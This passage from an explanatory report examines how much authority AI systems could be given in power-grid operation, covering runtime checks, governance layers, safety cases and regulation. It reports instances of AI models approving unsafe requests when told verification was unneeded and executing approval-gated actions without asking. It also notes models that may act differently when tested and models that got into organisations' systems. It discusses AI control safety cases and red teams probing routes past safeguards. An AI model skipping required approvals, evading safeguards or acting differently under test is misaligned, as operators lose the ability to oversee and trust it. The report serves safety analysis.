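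With the extra evidence, the check rejected 22 percent of safe requests, up from 3 percent, and reading meters on demand takes minutes. But every safe request in the test was within 1 percent of the voltage limit, and the check would almost never reject a safe request further from it. A cruder alternative, a plain safety margin of half a percent, reduced approvals of unsafe requests to 13 percent under wrong phase labels and eliminated them for the other three errors in the table, but it rejected 51 percent of safe requests.

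A utility can't multiply the AI's failure rate by the check's to get the combined failure rate, just as it can't with two AIs that share faults. If the AI and the check rely on the same wrong record, the check may let through nearly all of the AI's dangerous proposals.

### When language models can choose to check

Xia also let Anthropic's Claude models decide on the requests. When the models had access to the meters but no check was compulsory, they usually still compared the readings with the estimate. They were also cautious, allowing only 68 to 76 percent of the extra solar output that was safe. But a note in the data saying that verification wasn't needed led Claude Haiku 5.5 to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter.

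In another experiment, Xia gave the models the improved check as a tool. Haiku used it in 93 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all cases. Making the check compulsory didn't reduce violations. Among 164 unsafe requests, Haiku's decisions caused 10 violations when the check was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, while Sonnet's caused 11 and 14. These differences could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the violations came from actions that the check had passed, so a stricter requirement to use it could not have prevented them.

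The requirement did matter for a simple script that never used the check when it was optional, cutting its violations from 72 to none. A utility can't be sure that its next AI model will use an optional check as often as Haiku and Sonnet did, so it makes sense to enforce the check outside the AI.

Mylonas and colleagues tested enforcement of this kind on a simulated version of the Greek transmission grid. A separate program, which they call a governance layer, sits between the language model and its tools. It allows only approved tools, limits the number of steps, requires an operator's approval for actions with side effects, and makes sure the figures in an answer's results come from the tools. These rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models, including runs with malicious instructions. When the researchers removed the layer, one of the four models carried out all 45 actions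 that needed approval and never asked for it. The layer added only 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request.

The actions that needed approval were simulations and forecasts, not live switching. A test program acted as the operator and approved the proposals, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would notice a bad one. In three runs, the model asked to simulate the loss of one line when the user had requested two. It also chose the wrong tool or input in 11 of 310 routine runs. In one of these, it answered a question about demand with a genuine, correctly labeled forecast of generation.

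Permission rules therefore keep the AI within its role but, unlike a grid simulation, don't calculate what a permitted action will do. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes agents at RTE, the French grid operator, that can run N-1 studies on the company's simulator. Picault and Goubet want the tools to match each user's role and humans to explicitly approve critical actions.

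### Where the trust goes

Rafy states that the check's guarantee holds only if every command passes through the check, the equipment obeys only commands that the check has released, and the model exactly predicts the quantities that the limits cover. Engineers can test whether a command can bypass the check, as they would for any control system, but they can only approximate a perfect model.

A utility that relies on a runtime check is therefore trusting the grid model, the measurements and the list of limits instead of the AI. All three have failed before. A check using the 1996 western planning model would have simulated the grid incorrectly before that year's blackout, and one that monitored only the main Spanish grid in April 2025 would have missed the voltage that tripped the relay near Granada.

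This is still a good trade for most electrical decisions. Engineers can compare a grid model with recordings, measure a line's impedance and visit a substation to check a setting. They have no comparable way to predict how a language model will respond to a new message. The trade is worse for decisions that depend on facts outside the grid model, such as where a repair crew is.

### Safe steps with a bad ending

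A check that looks only one step ahead can approve a series of actions that ends badly. Suppose a line has a limit of 500 megawatts and would carry 560 if the AI did nothing. The AI uses a battery in the city to supply 100 megawatts, which reduces the flow to 460, but the battery can do this for only an hour. Each five-minute step passes the check until the battery runs out and the line is overloaded. A nearby power station could have replaced the battery, but it takes 20 minutes to start.

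*Backup-based safety filters*, developed mainly for robots and vehicles, address this problem. As *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup plan. It releases the action only if the backup can still bring the system to a safe state within a set time, without breaking a limit on the way. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the same test for learned controllers. If a later proposal fails the test, the filter can use the backup it has already shown to work.

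In the battery example, the backup plan is to start the power station and keep discharging the battery until the station is ready. After 40 minutes, the battery has 20 minutes left. Another step without the power station would leave only 15 minutes, so the program rejects that step and starts the station.

Some remedial action schemes already account for their own recent actions. When the Jim Bridger scheme calculates how much generation to trip, it subtracts whatever it has tripped in the last five seconds. It also can't trip more than two of the four coal units in one scan. Without such limits, a scheme could respond to several events in quick succession by disconnecting the whole plant.

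### Doing nothing when action is needed

If the AI proposes no action, the check has nothing to block. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) shows how much a controller's performance depends on good proposals. Malik tested controllers on a simulated 14-bus grid for up to 200 steps, with and without a check that simulated the next step and replaced unsafe actions. A learned controller lasted 164 steps on average without the check and 188 with it. A controller that chose at random among actions that passed the check lasted only 102. The learned controller sometimes failed before step 200 even when the check screened all its actions.

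The program should therefore also simulate inaction, and raise an alarm when waiting would break a limit. An alarm is enough only if operators have time to respond. In North America, they have up to 15 minutes to correct the most serious violations, which could lead to instability or a cascade. When only a second is available, a fixed scheme has to take over.

The utility also needs a plan for when the check stops working. If the state estimator or contingency analysis in Texas hasn't produced a solution for 30 minutes, operators issue an advisory to transmission companies and continue with manual assessments, according to ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 1158* (2024). PacifiCorp has a stricter rule for the Jim Bridger plant, which it runs. If the plant loses its RAS completely, its output has to drop to 1,300 megawatts so that the grid no longer relies on the scheme. A utility using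 an AI could likewise operate the grid close to its limits only while both the AI and its check are working.

### Studying every allowed action in advance

If the set of actions is small enough, engineers can do much of the checking offline by extending the test for false operation to everything the AI can do.

Jim Bridger's RAS has few enough possible actions that engineers could simulate each one as a false operation. In one scan, it can trip none, one or two of four coal units, which makes 11 possibilities. Planners also let it trip up to 627 megawatts from three wind farms. When the farms are at full output, that limit allows five of the seven possible combinations of farms, plus tripping none, which makes six possibilities. Multiplying the two gives 66 possible actions, including doing nothing.

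Suppose the list allows an AI to switch 20 devices, such as capacitors that support the voltage. Engineers choose 100 operating points and 1,000 contingencies, and they have 1,000 computers that each simulate one case per second. The total computing time depends on how many devices the AI is allowed to have out of their normal position at once.

| Devices switched at once | Combinations | Computing time |
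|---|---|---|
| At most one | 21 | 35 minutes |
| At most two | 211 | 6 hours |
| At most three | 1,351 | 38 hours |
| Any number | 1,048,576 | 3.3 years |

A cap of two or three devices makes the study practical, as long as a separate controller enforces the cap. The study covers sequences of actions too, because the flows and voltages after the grid has settled depend on which devices have switched, not the order in which they switched. Engineers would still need dynamic simulations of the switching, and a minimum time between actions so that one disturbance dies away before the next begins.

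A set of actions that passes would meet much the same standard as a RAS with "limited impact", provided the grid also stays safe when the AI does nothing. The approach suits routine voltage control and small changes in generation, but not the afternoon with the overloaded line C, when failing to act could cause a blackout.

Engineers should also choose the actions by their simulated effects rather than by how routine they seem. Anderson and colleagues report that operators turn first to actions that cost nothing, such as switching capacitors and lines. But connecting more lines tended to raise the voltage in Spain before the 2025 blackout.

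The offline study covers only 100 operating points, and the grid will pass through many others. Each time the AI proposes an action, a runtime check can test it at the grid's actual operating point. If a bad measurement causes the check to wrongly allow an action, the cap still limits the damage, but engineers can calculate by how much only for conditions close to those they studied.

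## Deciding how much authority the evidence supports

Human grid operators have wide authority, although nobody can list the situations they will face or prove what they will do. An operator can open lines, change the output of power stations and order utilities to cut off whole districts. If a person can have that authority without a contingency study, it seems unfair to demand one from an AI.

### What justifies an operator's authority

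The warrant for an operator is about the person, not about a set of conditions as it is for a relay scheme. In North America, an operator's warrant starts with an exam. NERC's *PER-003-2* requires companies to staff their real-time control positions with operators who hold a valid NERC certificate. Someone without a certificate may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it.

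NERC's *PER-005-2* requires a systematic training programme in which each company lists the tasks its operators perform, trains the operators in those tasks, and verifies that each operator can do each one. An earlier version, which FERC approved in 2010, also required emergency training for every operator. The companies list tasks, such as restoring power to a dead substation, but not the situations that might call for them.

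Some of these rules follow from the 2003 blackout. The alarm software in the Ohio utility's control room stopped working nearly two hours before the Sammis–Star line tripped, and the operators didn't know for much of that time. According to FERC, the task force urged NERC to require that operators be trained to "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity". Operators who work with AI will need the same skill.

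Written procedures and limits that engineers calculated offline also restrict operators' authority. In an emergency, operators can order load shedding, and other companies must comply unless the order is unsafe, illegal or impossible to carry out. Afterwards, investigators can listen to the recorded calls. The company may have to pay a fine, and the operator may lose their certificate.

The precedent of human operators shows that a contingency list isn't the only acceptable warrant. That precedent helps the case for AI only if an exam, a training record and a threat of punishment are as informative about a model as they are about a person.

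### What an exam shows about a model

An operator's exam covers a small part of what the job requires. Examiners can leave out the rest because people's abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can answer hard questions about voltage control can almost certainly count the lines on a diagram and notice when two messages conflict.

Skill at one task predicts skill at another less reliably in a model than in a person. Even the best models in the test by Kelly and colleagues were inconsistent on easy questions, especially visual ones, so a model could pass the operators' exam and still misread a control-room screen. Many of the exam questions, or close copies, may also have been in its training data.

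A simulator is a better test. If an operator handles 50 simulated emergencies in a year without a failure, that is statistical evidence only that the operator's failure rate is below about 6 percent. An AI can attempt thousands of simulated emergencies in a day, so its test record could easily become stronger than any operator's.

But utilities don't trust a person on test results alone. They have employed operators for decades and know that they tend to get tired, overlook alarms and hesitate to cut off customers. Shift patterns and procedures allow for these weaknesses. A model released last month has no such history, and its test results may be misleading if it detects that it is being tested. Its tests are much longer than an operator's exam, but they have to supply nearly all the evidence.

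### One model in many control rooms

Suppose a storm puts 100 control rooms in the same confusing situation, and each operator has a 1 percent chance of making a particular serious mistake. On average, one operator will make it. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more operators make it is about one in 13 million.

If all 100 rooms instead use the same model and it responds the same way everywhere, the average is still one mistake, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 rooms make it at once. A grid built to withstand the loss of one component at a time is unlikely to survive that. People share blind spots too. In 2011, most day-ahead studies in the Southwest left out the same lower-voltage network. But few human mistakes could spread as widely as a fault in a popular model.

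Speed makes mistakes harder to stop. An operator usually carries out one switching action at a time, often after a phone call in which someone could object. An AI could send a command every two seconds. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Limiting the number of commands would remove much of this danger, but also some of the benefit of speed.

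AI has an advantage in learning from incidents. When a human operator makes an error, other utilities have to read about it and retrain their staff, which can take years. A supplier can correct a model once and send the correction to every control room that uses it. But the corrected model may behave differently in other ways, so its test record has to start again.

The utility may not know about the change. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a supplier's update can alter an AI tool's behaviour without changing the configuration baseline that NERC's security rules require utilities to maintain. By contrast, a RAS owner who changes the scheme's logic has to send it back for review. A utility could avoid surprise updates by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers. It may have to do so anyway, because NERC's security rules currently rule out cloud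 services for control-room work, according to Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from a US national laboratory.

An AI can't be held personally accountable the way a human operator can, because it has no certificate or career to lose. The utility would have to answer for its actions, as it does for a relay's.

An opinion post on Energy Central goes further and argues that NERC should never let AI agents qualify for access to grid control systems as if they were vetted and trained staff. The post's reasons are that nobody can definitively audit a large language model, and that a problem may return in a slightly different form after a fix. The first reason would also rule out human operators, since nobody can definitively audit an operator's mind either. The second is stronger, because a retrained operator usually understands why the old decision was wrong and can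 apply the lesson to a new case, and it is hard to establish that a retrained model will do the same.

FERC staff's 2026 security audits already raised the issue of AI tools' access to protected systems, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. NERC wrote its certification rule for people, but the trainee role in it best fits a current AI. A trainee can do much of the work while a certified operator at the desk remains responsible.

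### The cost of waiting for a person

Supervision takes time, and in an emergency the delay can be harmful. The 2003 task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have prevented the cascade, but nobody disconnected it.

The Texas grid came close to collapse in February 2021. According to Kroposki's presentation, demand reached 69 gigawatts, more than the 67 expected in an extreme winter. Many power stations also failed in the cold. On 15 February the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for four minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes at that level, many more generators would have disconnected to protect themselves. The frequency never fell to the 59.3 hertz that would have triggered automatic load shedding, so the grid's survival depended on operators ordering utilities to disconnect customers,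 which they did with less than five minutes to spare.

Kroposki wants more automation, "especially in emergency condition", and describes floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. Load is also becoming less predictable. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues argue in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory, that people can no longer process the mix of consumer and industrial choices affecting the grid. Large computing sites can cut their demand or make it swing within seconds. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) reports NERC's view that this leaves operators little or no room to respond.

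These are good arguments for automation, but many of them support conventional automation. A language model that takes two seconds to answer can't help with an event that lasts one second. In Texas, a relay with a time delay could have covered the gap between 59.3 and 59.4 hertz.

General-purpose AI has more to offer in emergencies that last several minutes and involve scattered information. In the nearly eleven minutes before San Diego's 2011 blackout, no operator connected the warning from Imperial's software with the setting of the San Onofre scheme. An AI with access to both companies' data might have done so in the first minute.

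The AI might not have needed authority to act. If operators had taken three minutes to understand and approve its proposal, seven minutes would have remained. An AI that acts alone saves the time a person takes to decide, which matters most when that time is longer than the emergency allows.

The rate of proposals also matters. If an AI makes 20 proposals an hour and each takes four minutes to check, the operator has 80 minutes of work every hour. The operator will either delay some proposals or start approving them unread. An AI whose proposals are approved unread is acting alone, without the studies that should have justified letting it do so.

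### Safety cases

A utility that wants to give an AI more authority has to combine several kinds of evidence, because none is sufficient alone. Other industries combine evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain required a safety case for every offshore oil and gas installation after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The company makes the argument, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in it.

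The file that a RAS owner sends to the reliability coordinator works much like a safety case, except that NERC prescribes its contents. A safety case lets the owner choose the evidence, which is useful for AI because nobody yet knows what a complete checklist would contain.

Two papers from 2024 brought the method to advanced AI. Buhl, Sett and colleagues, in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, set out the parts a case needs: an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

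- Inability: the AI couldn't cause the harm even if it tried.
- Control: outside measures would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause the harm but won't.
- Deference: AI advisers that have earned trust judge it to be safe.

A human operator's authority depends mostly on trustworthiness, since an operator who wanted to black out a city could probably do it. But trustworthiness is the hardest of the first three to show for a current AI. Inability and control are more promising on a grid, because engineers can study the equipment an AI is allowed to operate even if they don't understand the AI.

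*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025), works through a control argument for an AI agent that might leak data from the company using it. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, makes the AI try to leak data past the company's safeguards, and the company measures how often the AI succeeds. The argument also requires that the red team got the AI to try as capably as it could, that the safeguards will work as well in real use, and that the company has extrapolated cautiously from the test. This approach doesn't require knowing the AI's intentions, but it fails if the real AI finds a route that the red team missed.

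Safety cases have a mixed record. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that it had missed the danger, largely because the people who wrote it already assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't.

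In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how much confidence a safety case for frontier AI deserves. They found this difficult, although the attempt helped to improve the case. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives soon. A utility has an easier task than an AI company because it needs to defend only one use, in a setting it largely controls.

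### A safety case for redispatch

Suppose a utility wants an AI to redispatch generation, which means moving output from one power station to another to reduce the load on the lines between them. A short safety case could look like this.

**Claim.** No command from the AI will take the grid outside its limits, either immediately or after the loss of any one component.

**Setting.** The AI may shift up to 100 megawatts of generation from one of ten named power stations to another. It may change the shift once every 15 minutes, and only one shift can be in force at a time. It can read forecasts, maintenance logs and messages, but its only output is three numbers: the station to lower, the station to raise and the amount. A separate controller enforces these rules. If the AI stops working or an operator switches it off, the controller gradually returns the stations to the operators' schedule.

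**Evidence.** The argument has five steps.

| Step | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No permitted shift breaks a limit | Simulations of every shift at full size | Wrong line ratings or an inaccurate grid model |
| The controller enforces the rules | Proof or exhaustive testing of a short program | A wrong setting |
| The controller disarms the AI when conditions are unsuitable | Tests with missing, frozen and false measurements | A condition that nobody measures |
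| The grid doesn't need the AI | Simulations with the AI doing nothing | Operators who come to rely on it |
| The AI can't reach the equipment in any other way | Network inspection and a red team | A configuration error or an unknown flaw |

Ten stations allow 90 shifts, because any of the ten can lower its output while any of the other nine raises its output. With 100 operating points and 1,000 contingencies, engineers have nine million cases to simulate. If each case takes one second, 1,000 computers would finish in two and a half hours.

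For the most part, engineers need to simulate only the full 100-megawatt shift. In a DC power flow, the flow on each line changes in proportion to the shift, so a line that is within its rating at 0 and at 100 megawatts is also within it at 60. Voltage doesn't change proportionally, so they should also simulate some intermediate amounts.

The controller arms the AI only when all 90 shifts are safe. To cover operating points outside the original 100, it could repeat the 90 shifts from the grid's current state. Each repeat would take 90,000 cases, ten times as many as the large real-time studies in the western grid. A utility could manage this with more computers.

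The argument for the first four steps doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. It would hold even if the AI misread every message and chose the worst permitted shift each time. The fourth step still needs monitoring, because if the utility uses the AI's help to justify sending more power down a line, the grid will begin to depend on the AI and the argument will no longer apply.

The last step is the hardest to support. A relay can't look for another route to a breaker, but an AI with access to the utility's network might find one, much as the models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents got into real organisations' systems. A red team can show that particular routes are closed, but not that it has tried them all. This step would be much stronger if the AI's only outgoing connection were a link that physically carries only three numbers. The utility would have to inspect the arrangement again after any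 change to its network.

With that separation, the case looks about as good as the one for a RAS with limited impact. The nine million simulations cover only the commands that pass through the controller, so they would be weak evidence if the separation were missing.

The benefit is modest because conventional programs already adjust power stations automatically. The AI is useful mainly because it can read reports from the stations. If a station reports that a pump is failing, for example, the AI could move output elsewhere before the station trips. But it would be disarmed whenever the grid couldn't tolerate a bad shift in output, which includes most serious emergencies.

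It is also unclear whether anyone outside the utility would have to review the AI. FERC (2017) reproduces a definition of a remedial action scheme (RAS) as one that detects "predetermined" conditions and automatically takes corrective action, so an AI that responds to a message nobody anticipated may not qualify. The definition also excludes sequences that only an operator can start and automatic generation control, the conventional system that continually adjusts power stations. The San Onofre scheme was not reviewed because of a definition, so a utility would be wise to submit an AI to the reliability coordinator for review even if the rules don't require it.

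### Current official positions

Official bodies mostly support using AI as an adviser. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treats the technology as support for operators, who still make the decisions. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Energy Department, focus on the potential benefits for reliability. Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from the Texas reliability organisation, calls AI "a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators" and recommends fitting it into NERC's existing rules.

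The guidance from CISA and its partners is the most specific. It states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for equipment that controls physical processes. It advises companies to check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI, to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop, to set thresholds for returning to conventional systems, and to plan how to bypass the AI when it fails.

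This does not ban autonomous action. The guidance defines safety as physical safety, and in the redispatch case a conventional controller determines what is physically safe, while the AI chooses among the remaining options. It seems reasonable to read the guidance as allowing this arrangement, but the agencies have not endorsed that reading, and all of their guidance is voluntary.

The United States has few binding rules for AI in the electricity sector. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation and did not expect standards to keep up with adoption. They suggest that high-consequence actions, such as autonomous protection, may need hybrid designs with fallbacks and manual modes. The *Affordable Innovation for the Grid Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Energy Department assess how grid operators use AI and what limits its adoption,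 but it wouldn't set a standard for letting AI act.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act requires suppliers of such systems to manage risks, keep logs, meet requirements for accuracy and robustness, and design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

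The Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. That might include an AI that relieves overloads but not one that handles routine dispatch. The Act lets suppliers in this category assess their own compliance without an outside body, whereas a North American RAS that trips a few generators faces a stricter review.

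### Matching authority to evidence

The evidence from the earlier steps supports different amounts of authority.

| Authority | Evidence needed | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Error rates on realistic tasks; operators who can recognise bad advice | Partly |
| Act after approval | Enforced permissions; evidence that operators reject bad proposals in the time available | Permissions yes, in simulation; operators hardly at all |
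| Act alone within a studied envelope | Simulation of every permitted action and of no action; an enforced cap; isolation; a fallback | The methods exist for small sets of actions, but each utility must do the work |
| Act alone without a studied envelope | A low failure rate in a representative sample of emergencies, or a proof; evidence about shared faults | No |

Most current proposals limit AI to advising people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that gives operators recommendations so they can decide faster. *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) proposes AI agents as co-pilots that leave engineers in control.

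Advice can still do harm if operators trust it too much, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much they should trust it. In a demonstration by Dziho, a small classifier labelled points on a grid as normal or at risk from abnormal voltage. It was right 84 percent of the time but missed five of the 21 points at risk, so an operator who checked only the flagged points would have overlooked those five.

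**Act after approval.** In one alarm tool that Kroposki presents, the operator answers yes or no to each proposal. The example proposals are to restart a communications link, rerun a power-flow calculation and redispatch generation. The same keystroke approves rerunning the calculation, which is harmless, and redispatching generation, which may not be.

Requiring approval helps only if operators catch the AI's errors, and they may catch a smaller share as the AI improves. Suppose 1 percent of the AI's proposals are bad and operators catch 90 percent of those. One proposal in 1,000 is then both bad and approved. If a better AI makes only one bad proposal in 1,000, operators may become less watchful and catch only half. One proposal in 2,000 is then bad and approved, so a tenfold improvement in the AI only halves the rate of approved errors.

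Nobody knows how much protection approval gives until utilities test it. They can do this by mixing known bad proposals into simulator sessions, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans.

Letting the AI act alone within a studied envelope relies less on people's attention than requiring approval does, because a controller enforces the limits every time. For a small, well-studied set of actions, it may be safer than approval by a busy operator. The levels of authority therefore apply to individual actions rather than to the AI as a whole. The same AI could redispatch generation on its own, ask before disconnecting customers, and only advise on closing a line after repairs.

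Human operators have the authority to act alone in emergencies, without a studied envelope. An AI may eventually earn the same authority in a similar way, through a long record of supervised work. The utility would keep every action the AI proposed, including those that operators rejected, and determine afterwards whether the AI or the operators were right. It would need to simulate the rejected proposals, because their effects were never observed.

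Such a record takes years to build, and suppliers replace their models much faster than that. A utility can continue its record by keeping the old version, but it then gives up the newer model's abilities. If it switches, it needs evidence that the new model is at least as safe in the situations where the old one proved safe. Until it has that evidence, the new model should work under supervision.
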